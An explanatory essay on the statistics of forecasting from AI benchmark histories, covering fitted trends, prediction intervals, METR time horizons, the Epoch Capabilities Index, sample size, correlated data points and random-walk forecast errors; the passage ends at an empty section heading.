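# How much data a benchmark trend needs before it can support a forecast

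## What a benchmark trend is and what a forecast from it assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers release new models every few months, so a widely used benchmark soon builds up a benchmark history, which is the dated results of successive models on one test or index. Forecasters fit a line or curve to this history and extend it past the last result to estimate how capable later models will be. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many developers have committed to safety measures that depend on what their models can do. Forecasts can give these developers time to prepare those measures before their models reach a dangerous level.

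Typically, someone has a chart of a dozen dated benchmark results that rise over time and wants to predict next year's value. Extending the line takes a minute, but judging whether to trust the prediction takes longer and requires some information that isn't on the chart.

### From a test result to a forecast

Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes benchmarks as finite collections of datasets and metrics that serve as measuring instruments, often without any formal notion of validity or calibration. Like other instruments, they work over a limited range. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* gives the example of a 1,000-question test. If the questions are all about equally hard, the test is very sensitive to differences between models near that level and insensitive elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range of models, but the results are noisier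 because few questions are at each difficulty level.

Each data point in a benchmark trend pairs a result with a date, usually the day the developer released the model rather than the day somebody tested it. Many trends include only frontier models, those that had the best result on the measure when they came out.

The simplest fitted trend is a straight line, $y = a + bx + e$, where $x$ is the release date, $y$ the result, $a$ the height of the line at $x = 0$ and $b$ its slope. The residual $e$ is the gap between a data point and the line. Least-squares fitting picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible.

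On an invented index, the best models score 100, 112, 118 and 131 in four successive years. The least-squares line rises by 9.9 points a year and leaves residuals of −0.4, +1.7, −2.2 and +0.9. The line appears to fit very well, since it accounts for 98% of the variance, and extending it by one year gives 140.

The forecast of 140 is uncertain partly because the slope is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the slope, which is the range of slopes compatible with the data if the true trend is a straight line with random scatter, runs from 5.9 to 13.9 points a year. This interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty in next year's result, because the height of the line is also uncertain and next year's model will have a residual of its own. Adding the two slopes to the end of the line would therefore give too narrow a range, 136 to 144. A prediction interval includes all three sources of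 uncertainty. It is the range in which a future result should fall with a stated probability if the assumed model holds. Here the 95% prediction interval runs from about 126 to 154, so the four points don't rule out a year without progress.

More data reduce the uncertainty about the trend line, eventually to almost nothing, but future models will still scatter around it. A prediction interval therefore stays wide long after the slope appears to be known precisely.

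### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task.

Kwa and colleagues built the measure from 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person a second or so; one asks which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a financial backtesting tool by writing custom code for graphics processors. Experienced professionals worked through most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail. For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve to these outcomes:

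$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $p$ is the probability that the model completes it. The fit estimates $h$ and $\beta$. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $h$ at 60 minutes, $\beta$ at 1 and natural logarithms, the curve gives 80% success on 15-minute tasks, 50% on one-hour tasks and 20% on four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, has a similar curve. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes.

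The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not by how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the same tasks much faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

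All those runs yield one number per model, and that number becomes a single data point in a second fit, of the logarithm of the horizon against release date:

$$\log_2 h_i = a + b\,d_i + e_i$$

On this base-2 scale, the slope $b$ is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is $1/b$, and a residual of +1 means that a model has twice the horizon the trend implies. Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend to a dozen frontier models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of 2 seconds, to its o3 in 2025, with 110 minutes. They estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. The residual of o3 was positive and hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.006), which they took as a hint that the pace had increased.

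METR got the interval of 166 to 240 days by randomly resampling the task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and refitting the trend each time. The interval reflects the luck of which tasks were in the suite, with the list of models held fixed. It is an interval for the slope, not a prediction interval for the next model. It is also narrower than one might expect from the error bars on individual models' horizons, which have typically been a factor of two in each direction. A batch of unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, so it lifts the trend line but barely changes its slope.

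### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most single benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near the maximum, the state known as saturation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

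$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ a slope for how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The resemblance to METR's curve is close, but nobody times any humans here. The fit has to infer the difficulties from the scores themselves.

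That is possible because some models have taken more than one benchmark. Suppose that model A has taken only an easy test and scored 50%, and model C has taken only a hard test and also scored 50%. These scores alone don't show how A and C compare. Now suppose that model B takes both tests and scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, B's capability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's. The difficulties are therefore four units apart, and so are the capabilities of A and C. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs, and estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by least squares.

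The data determine only relative positions, because stretching or shifting the whole scale would not change any predicted score. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale of the public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI fits all the models together, so new results can slightly change the values of old models. METR fits each model separately, so its old values change only if METR changes its tasks or its method.

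The equation does not include dates or computing power, so the method did not guarantee that the capabilities of frontier models would rise roughly in a straight line over time, as they did. Ho and colleagues estimated the rise at 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, about the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the line three years, to October 2028, and projected about 4.4 units, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. The uncertainty in the slope alone gives a three-year gain of 1.35 to 2.0 units, without accounting for scatter around the line.

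### Four assumptions behind any extrapolation

Kwa and colleagues extended METR's line to a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They said most of their uncertainty lay outside that interval, because the trend might change and the tasks might not resemble real work. Every extrapolation, meaning any reading of a fitted trend at a date after the last data point, has this problem because it relies on assumptions. More data can test some of these assumptions much better than others.

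A forecast from a trend assumes that the measure means the same thing along the whole line. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. More tasks of each length could reveal other uneven stretches, but those tasks would have to exist first. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the suite it was using in mid-2026. It is also unclear what a horizon of three years would mean, since all of METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration (METR, 2026).

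For a benchmark score to keep its meaning, it must also keep its relation to whatever the forecaster cares about. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's internal data, that the length of real research tasks AI completes at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart implies. Kwa and colleagues had found that models do worse on "messier" tasks but improve on them at a similar rate. Both findings could be right, because those messier tasks were still scored automatically. METR has since moved closer to real research work by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none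 of them useful, a failure that testing ten more models on the old suite would not have revealed.

The data points must also represent the models the forecast is about. Extending a line fitted to frontier models gives a forecast for next year's best model, not a typical one. METR warns that its published results are not a complete record of the most capable systems. Of the four assumptions, this is the easiest to check with more data, because researchers can test the missing models and see whether adding them changes the line.

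A forecast also assumes a shape for the curve. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means a constant doubling time. METR found that this exponential trend fitted the horizons of 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or a hyperbolic one. METR did not try to fit an S-shaped logistic curve, because its early part looks just like an exponential and small differences in the data would imply very different ceilings. More data can rule out shapes that fit the observed range poorly, but it cannot distinguish between shapes that agree up to the last data point and diverge after it.

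Finally, a forecast assumes that the process that produced the past trend will continue. Ho and colleagues tested a case where it didn't by fitting their trend only to data up to September 2024, a date they deliberately chose as the worst case. The extended line was slightly too low for the following year, probably because developers had begun to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A larger change may be under way. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to METR's report, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Outsiders can check this only in part because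 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

No number of data points from before October 2025 could have established that the old pace would last. A longer history shows how often the pace has changed, and frequent new results help a forecaster notice a change soon after it happens. But the forecaster has to judge whether next year will be like last year, and defend that judgement on the basis of research, money and computing power.

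### Sufficiency

A benchmark history has enough data to support a forecast when its prediction interval at the intended forecast distance is no wider than the error the user can tolerate, and when the assumptions that data can test have survived testing. The forecast distance is the time between the last data point and the date being forecast. A dozen data points may therefore be enough for one forecast but too few for one that looks further ahead or must be more precise.

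For example, in METR's early work, Kwa and colleagues started with nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the horizon doubled about every six months, but the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. Over one quarter, the slower pace multiplies the horizon by 1.4 and the faster one by 2, so a user who can tolerate a factor-of-two error could use either, ignoring scatter. But the team wanted to forecast when the horizon would reach one month, or 167 hours. Starting from one hour, that takes 7.4 doublings, which is 3.7 years at the slower pace and less than two at the faster one. They judged that no extrapolation from these data would be robust, so they wrote 66 new tasks that take people between one and thirty seconds, easy enough for models as weak as GPT-2, and extended the history back to 2019.

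## How many data points a fitted trend needs

Statisticians who forecast business figures are often asked how few data points are enough, and they have no number to give. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007), in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models*, calculated the bare minimum for three common types of seasonal model. They warned that meeting it does not ensure adequate estimates, because how much more data a forecaster needs depends on how noisy the data are. They found no simple rule and considered the published tables of sample sizes overly simplified.

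Textbooks often recommend at least 30 observations to fit an ARIMA model, a common type that predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. In *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, Rob Hyndman sees no justification for this "magic number of 30". The sample has to grow with the number of parameters and the randomness in the data, and a fixed minimum accounts for neither. METR's original trend, with 12 frontier models, falls far short of 30, but that alone is no reason to reject it.

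### The arithmetic minimum

Least-squares fitting needs more data points than parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its height and its slope, so it always fits two points perfectly and leaves no residuals for estimating the scatter. A third point provides the first evidence of scatter, so three is the arithmetic minimum for a straight-line trend.

More elaborate models need more data points. Exponential smoothing forecasts from an average of past values, weighted toward recent ones. With a seasonal pattern added, it needs at least nine quarterly or 17 monthly observations, according to *Know your time series*, which takes the figures from Hyndman and Kostenko. Forecasting software also enforces minimums. SAS's *Data Requirements* gives a minimum of 15 observations for one setting, though according to the manual, results might be poor without many more.

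To find how many data points a model needs, Hyndman would first check that there are enough to estimate the model, then test how well it forecasts data it has not seen. A short series has too few observations to set some aside for that test, so he instead uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes each parameter. He tried this on the 144 series with fewer than 20 observations in the M-competition, a forecasting contest. For 127 of them, the software chose a model with at most one parameter. A textbook version of the exercise, *Forecasting very short time series*, reports a different split between models with one parameter and models with none, but the same total. In series this short, models with more than one or two parameters tend to forecast poorly because their parameter estimates are so uncertain.

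The textbook recommends a variant, AICc, with an extra charge for short series. For a least-squares fit it is, up to a constant,

$$\text{AICc} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\sum e_i^2}{n}\right) + 2k + \frac{2k(k+1)}{n-k-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $k$ the number of parameters, counting the size of the scatter as one. A straight line has $k = 3$ and a parabola $k = 4$. With six data points, the parabola gets the better score only if it cuts the sum of squared residuals by a factor of about 150. With 12 points it has to cut the sum by about a third, and with 20 points by 15%. By this criterion, six points will almost never justify anything more complicated than a straight line, even if the true trend is bending. Kwa and colleagues were similarly cautious with their 12 frontier models. They thought that curves with more parameters than an exponential would be more likely to follow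 the noise than to predict well.

### How intervals narrow as points accumulate

For a straight line, the standard formulas show what each extra data point contributes. The scatter around the line is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum e_i^2}{n-2}}$$

and the standard error of the slope, the typical amount by which chance moves it, is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average release date. The slope is uncertain when the points scatter widely or when their dates lie close together. The 95% confidence interval is $b \pm t \cdot \text{SE}(b)$. The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom and allows for the fact that $s$ is itself only an estimate. It is 12.7 for three points, 3.18 for five, 2.31 for ten and 2.10 for 20, and it never falls below 1.96.

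The 95% prediction interval for a new result at date $x_0$ is

$$\hat{y}_0 \pm t\,s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $\hat{y}_0$ is the height of the fitted line at $x_0$. Under the root, the 1 stands for the new model's own scatter and $1/n$ for the uncertain height of the line. The last term stands for the uncertain slope, which matters more the further $x_0$ is from the middle of the data.

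The table applies these formulas to an invented benchmark history on a base-2 logarithmic scale. Its data points are evenly spaced over two years and scatter by 0.34 doublings, so a typical model is about 27% above or below the trend.

| Data points | Multiplier $t$ | 95% interval for the slope (doublings a year) | 95% prediction interval three months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | ±3.1 | 78 times higher or lower |
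| 5 | 3.18 | ±0.68 | 2.8 times higher or lower |
| 10 | 2.31 | ±0.39 | 1.9 times higher or lower |
| 20 | 2.10 | ±0.26 | 1.7 times higher or lower |

Three points are too few for a useful forecast here. Five give a much better one, mostly because the multiplier falls by three quarters. Beyond ten points, the forecast improves only slowly, and even unlimited data would leave it uncertain by a factor of 1.6.

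If a user can tolerate an error of a factor of two in this forecast, nine evenly spaced points are enough. If the scatter were half as large, five would be enough. If the scatter were more than 0.51 doublings, no number of points would be enough, because the new model's own scatter would already exceed the tolerance.

### A worked example with six time horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on an expanded set of tasks. Six of these estimates are enough to illustrate the formulas with real data.

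| Model | Release date | Days after GPT-4 | 50% horizon (minutes) | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 713 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 764 | 121 | 6.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 800 | 101 | 6.66 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 986 | 320 | 8.32 |

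The fit below uses an illustrative subset of models. METR's own fit used more models and gave a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. Claude Opus 4 was not a frontier model on this measure, since o3 already had a longer horizon.

The average date is day 690, and the squared distances from it add up to 616,790. The least-squares slope is 0.00656 doublings a day, so the horizon doubles every 153 days. The scatter $s$ is 0.34 doublings. Dividing it by the square root of 616,790, which is 785, gives the slope a standard error of 0.00043. With six points, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors on either side of the slope, from 0.00535 to 0.00776 doublings a day, which corresponds to a doubling time of 129 to 187 days. The doubling-time range is lopsided because doubling time is the inverse of the slope. If the slope's interval had reached zero, the doubling time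 would have had no upper limit.

Without GPT-4, the other five values give a noticeably different picture.

| | All six values | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 153 days | 118 days |
| 95% confidence interval | 129 to 187 days | 76 to 257 days |
| $R^2$ | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Scatter $s$ (doublings) | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Forecast for 5 February 2026 | 6 h 40 min | 8 h 57 min |
| 95% prediction interval | 3 h 5 min to 14 h 28 min | 3 h 9 min to 25 h 29 min |

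Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR estimates its horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. That is inside both prediction intervals but well above both central forecasts. The forecast fitted to five values was closer, but its interval was so wide that almost any plausible result would have fallen inside it.

The comparison is not quite fair, because METR changed its method in between. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake that had made its fitted success curves too shallow. The mistake had inflated the horizons of strong models and tended to depress those of weak ones (METR, 2026). The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The six January values predate it, so their slope is probably a little too steep. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6, from before the correction, as about 14.5 hours. That is right at the upper limit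 of the six-value interval and well inside the five-value interval.

### One distant point

Most of the trend's apparent precision comes from GPT-4, one of its six data points. Removing GPT-4 cuts the sum of squared distances from the average date by 93%, to 45,470, and more than triples the standard error of the slope. Having one fewer data point also raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 3.18, but this matters much less.

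A distant point deserves some of this influence, since a long baseline makes the slope estimate more precise. But the narrow interval depends on the assumption that the horizon grew at a constant rate from March 2023 onwards. The subset has no models from the next 23 months, so there is almost no way to check this assumption with it. Someone who doubts the assumption should give more weight to the five-value interval, which is about three times as wide.

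The six-value fit also depends on GPT-4's horizon, which METR put at 5.4 minutes before January 2026 and now puts at 3.5. Restoring the old value, with nothing else changed, lengthens the doubling time from 153 days to 171. The fit to METR's full history is less sensitive to its earliest value. METR says the trend changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. That sixfold difference is 2.6 doublings in a history that spans nearly 12, and other early models also constrain the line.

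The standard way to find such points is a leave-one-out check. The forecaster removes each data point in turn, refits the line to the rest, and records the new slope and forecast. In the example, only removing GPT-4 changes the result much. Removing any one of the five later models leaves the doubling time between 151 and 155 days and the forecast for February 2026 between 6.2 and 7.2 hours.

The residuals would not have shown this, because a point so far from the rest pulls the line towards itself. GPT-4 is just 8% above the six-value line, closer to it than any other model. The five-value line, extended back to March 2023, gives a horizon of about one minute, less than a third of GPT-4's. GPT-4's horizon is still compatible with that line, because the prediction interval at that date runs from four seconds to 16 minutes. The five later models therefore provide very little information about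 2023.

A forecaster with few models can also resample them at random, with replacement, and refit the line thousands of times. If GPT-4 is one of six models, about a third of the resamples would omit it, so the spread of slopes would show how much the slope depends on that model. Kwa and colleagues included resampling in their sensitivity analysis. They had little confidence in a trend fitted only to 2024 and 2025 because it was based on seven frontier models.

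### The limits of R²

Charts of benchmark trends often come with an $R^2$, the share of the variance in the results that the line accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum e_i^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

In the example, $R^2$ is 0.98 with GPT-4 and 0.92 without it, even though the data points scatter slightly more around the six-value line, which includes GPT-4. $R^2$ is higher because GPT-4's very short horizon makes the total variance, the denominator in $R^2$, nearly eight times as large, so the higher value is not a reason to prefer the longer history. Almost any steadily rising history that covers many doublings will have a high $R^2$, whether or not the line predicts the next model well.

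With three data points, a fitted trend needs an $R^2$ above 0.994 to rule out a flat line at the usual 95% level, so even an $R^2$ of 0.98 is compatible with no upward trend. With ten points, an $R^2$ of 0.40 is enough. An $R^2$ is therefore hard to interpret without the number of data points.

A trend fitted to three points can give a bad forecast even when the fit is almost perfect. The three Anthropic models in the table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, lie very close to a line with a doubling time of 113 days and an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Even with the huge multiplier for three points, the 95% prediction interval for Anthropic's next model runs only from 6 hours 45 minutes to 10 hours 16 minutes. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, above the interval, and METR's first figure for it was even higher.

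The three points are within 1% of their line, but METR's error bars for a single model have typically been a factor of two in each direction, so the close fit must be mostly luck. The multiplier of 12.7 allows for lucky alignments on average, but not for choosing three points because they line up. A forecaster would have done better here to ignore the fit and assume a scatter like the larger group's.

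### Correlated points and effective sample size

All these intervals assume that the residuals, the models' distances from the trend, are independent. But developers often build a new model on the previous one, or release several versions of the same model together. If one version is above the trend, the others probably are too, so including them all adds much less information than including the same number of unrelated models.

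The effective sample size is the number of independent points that would give the same precision. For the average of $n$ values that all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If a developer releases three versions of a model on one day and their residuals have a correlation of 0.8, the three count as about 1.15 independent points. A forecaster who treats them as three independent points will get intervals that are too narrow.

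In a history with one model after another, the correlation is usually strongest between neighbours. If it fades geometrically with distance, starting from $\rho$ between adjacent models, a common approximation for a long series is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

With $\rho$ at 0.5, twelve data points carry about as much information as four independent ones, and the ordinary formula would understate the standard error of the slope by a factor of roughly 1.7. A history short enough for this to matter is also too short to measure $\rho$ accurately, so the forecaster has to judge $\rho$ from what is known about the models, such as who built them and which ones share a base model.

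Correlation shared by all the models, such as that caused by a task suite that happens to be easy, does little harm to a slope. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38 even after adjusting for task length and model ability. Correlation is damaging when it affects only some stretches of the history. If three neighbouring models do well because of the same training method, they can tilt the end of the line and make a one-off gain look like a faster trend.

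The same issue arises within each of METR's data points. Its roughly 230 tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks. When METR compared different success curves, it also left out whole families at a time, because the remaining tasks in a family would have made a missing one too easy to predict. METR normally estimates a separate steepness for each model's success curve, but a version with one steepness for all models predicted the missing families best, which is another warning about extra parameters.

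Forecasters can do the same with a trend by leaving out one developer at a time. In the six-value example, OpenAI's three models all lie above the line and two of Anthropic's three lie below it, although with so few models this could easily be chance. OpenAI's models alone give a doubling time of 148 days, compared with 113 for Anthropic's. That gap is weak evidence of a real difference in pace, because each figure is based on only three models and the two cover different periods: OpenAI's goes back to GPT-4 in 2023, while Anthropic's starts in 2025. Leaving out developers can't reveal an error that affects all six values, which come from a single organisation's tests.

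## How far ahead a history of a given length can be projected

The six time horizons in the worked example span only 2.7 years. A straight line fitted to them gives a 95% prediction interval of a factor of 2.5 either way one year after the last model, and a factor of 3.9 after three years. These intervals are surprisingly narrow for such a short history because the standard formula assumes that one model's deviation from the line doesn't carry over to later models. If deviations do carry over, uncertainty grows much faster as the forecast extends further ahead, and the span of the history matters more than the number of data points in it.

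### Fixed trends and random walks

Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year on average, and this year's best model scores 5 points more than expected. If the test just happened to suit that model, the extra points won't carry over to later models, and next year's forecast should stay the same. A straight-line fit assumes this kind of noise around a fixed trend.

Alternatively, the developer may have found a better training method that everyone else then adopts. Later models keep the 5 points and build on them, so the whole future path moves up. The simplest model of this is a random walk with drift:

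$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the result at step $t$, $\mu$ is the drift (the average change per step), and $n_t$ is a random shock that carries over into all later values.

Even a forecaster who knows $\mu$ exactly will be much less certain about a random walk than about a fixed trend several years ahead. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points in both models, the typical error around a fixed trend is 5 points however far ahead the forecast goes. In a random walk, the shocks add up but partly cancel, so the typical error grows with the square root of the number of years, from 5 points after one year to 10 after four and 20 after sixteen.

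The textbook chapter *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits a model with each kind of trend to annual visitor numbers. Both models give growth of about 0.17 million visitors a year, but the prediction intervals are much wider for the stochastic trend, in which shocks accumulate.

Benchmark histories probably contain both kinds of noise, and a short history rarely shows which one dominates. Technology costs present the same problem, but with much more data to test forecasts on. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that most of their cost histories were much too short for the usual statistical tests of whether shocks accumulate. They chose the random walk partly because it forecast better on average, especially over short horizons.

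### Farmer and Lafond's formula

Farmer and Lafond work with the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, observed once a year. To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, they take the latest value and add $\tau$ times the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. That average is the last value minus the first, divided by $m$, because the values in between cancel. Those values help estimate the noise but don't affect the estimated rate.

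Let $K$ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. Over $\tau$ future years, the shocks add $\tau K^2$ to the expected squared error. The estimated rate also has an error, with variance $K^2/m$, because it is an average of $m$ noisy changes. This error accumulates each year, so after $\tau$ years it is $\tau$ times as large and its square is $\tau^2$ times as large, which adds $\tau^2K^2/m$. Past and future shocks are independent, so the total expected squared error is $\tau K^2 + \tau^2K^2/m$.

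The forecaster doesn't know $K$ and has to estimate it from the same $m$ changes. Measured in units of that estimate, $\hat K$, the expected squared error is

$$\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)\times\frac{m-1}{m-3}$$

The fraction on the right accounts for the uncertainty in $\hat K$. It is 3 for four changes, 2 for five and 1.12 for twenty. With three changes, the expected squared error is infinite, because three changes are sometimes almost equal by chance. The estimated noise is then close to zero, and the error is very large relative to it. The formula therefore needs $m$ to be greater than 3, or at least five yearly values. A forecaster with three changes can still calculate a prediction interval, but it will be very wide.

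The table gives the square root of the formula, which is the typical error in units of yearly noise. It also gives the share of the squared error that comes from estimating the rate, which is $\tau/(m+\tau)$.

| Years ahead | Typical error, $m=5$ | Share from the rate | Typical error, $m=20$ | Share from the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 17% | 1.1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 50% | 2.6 | 20% |
| 20 | 14.1 | 80% | 6.7 | 50% |

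For a technology whose cost fluctuates by about 10% a year around its trend, a forecast error of 14.1 units is a factor of about 4, and an error of 6.7 units is a factor of about 2. Even if the rate were known perfectly, the error at 20 years would be 4.5 units.

The accumulated shocks and the error in the rate contribute equally to the forecast error when the forecast distance $\tau$ equals the span of the history, $m$. At shorter distances the shocks matter more, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the distance. At longer distances the error in the rate matters more, because $\tau^2/m$ grows faster than $\tau$, and doubling the distance nearly doubles the typical error.

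### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected cost data for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They backtested from each past year in turn, estimating the rate and noise from the last five changes and forecasting every later year in the data. Five changes is a very short window, but it allowed them to make 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead.

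The errors grew with distance at about the predicted pace, but squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicted, so typical errors were about 40% larger than expected. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, warned that calculated intervals tend to be too narrow, because models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests.

Farmer and Lafond put the gap down to autocorrelation. A year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another one, so the shocks cancel less than independent shocks would. They let part of each shock carry over into the next year's change:

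$$y_t - y_{t-1} = \mu + v_t + \theta v_{t-1}$$

With $\theta$ set to 0.63, the predicted errors matched the actual errors well for most forecast distances up to 20 years. When the history and the forecast distance are both long, that value multiplies the squared error by about 1.9.

Accounting for autocorrelation can change a single forecast substantially. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be above its 2013 level. Without autocorrelation, the same inputs give a little over 1%.

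The match is less impressive than it sounds because Farmer and Lafond chose $\theta = 0.63$ to fit these errors. Estimating $\theta$ from each cost history and averaging the results gave only 0.25, which their tests rejected as too low to explain the errors. The higher value may compensate for other flaws in the model. Still, that single value worked across many forecast distances and technologies.

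Farmer and Lafond compared forecasts based on windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 changes. Longer windows gave better forecasts, and the errors shrank about as much as they would have if the rate of progress had been constant. Some technologies did change pace, but not often or severely enough for the older data to make the forecasts worse.

A forecaster today will probably do somewhat worse than Farmer and Lafond did. They used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, which someone forecasting halfway through could not have done. This probably excluded some technologies whose early progress stalled. Even among the technologies they kept, progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons.

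### Forecasting from experience instead of time

Forecasters can try to project further ahead by using whatever drives progress, instead of time, as the predictor. The best-known example is the experience curve, or Wright's law, under which a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, ran similar backtests on 51 of the 53 technologies. The experience curve did only slightly better than the plain time trend, even though the backtests gave it a big advantage by using the industry's actual future production.

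The reason is that cumulative production usually grows at a steady exponential rate, so it contains almost the same information as the date. In the error formula of Lafond and colleagues, the accumulated shocks still contribute $\tau$, but the term for the estimated rate becomes

$$\frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{\sigma_x^2 + r_p^2}$$

where $r_p$ and $r_f$ are the past and future growth rates of cumulative production and $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of past growth. If growth never changes, the second fraction equals 1 and the formula is the same as for a time trend. If past growth varied a lot, the fraction is smaller, because the data show more clearly how cost responds to production. If future growth is twice as fast as a steady past, the term quadruples, because the forecast covers twice as much new experience.

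The same reasoning applies to a benchmark history plotted against the computing power used to train the models. If computing power has grown steadily, the plot will hardly improve a forecast that assumes the growth will continue. The plot is more useful for asking what would happen if investment slowed, provided that computing power causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues make the same reservation about whether production causes costs to fall.

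### Irregular model releases

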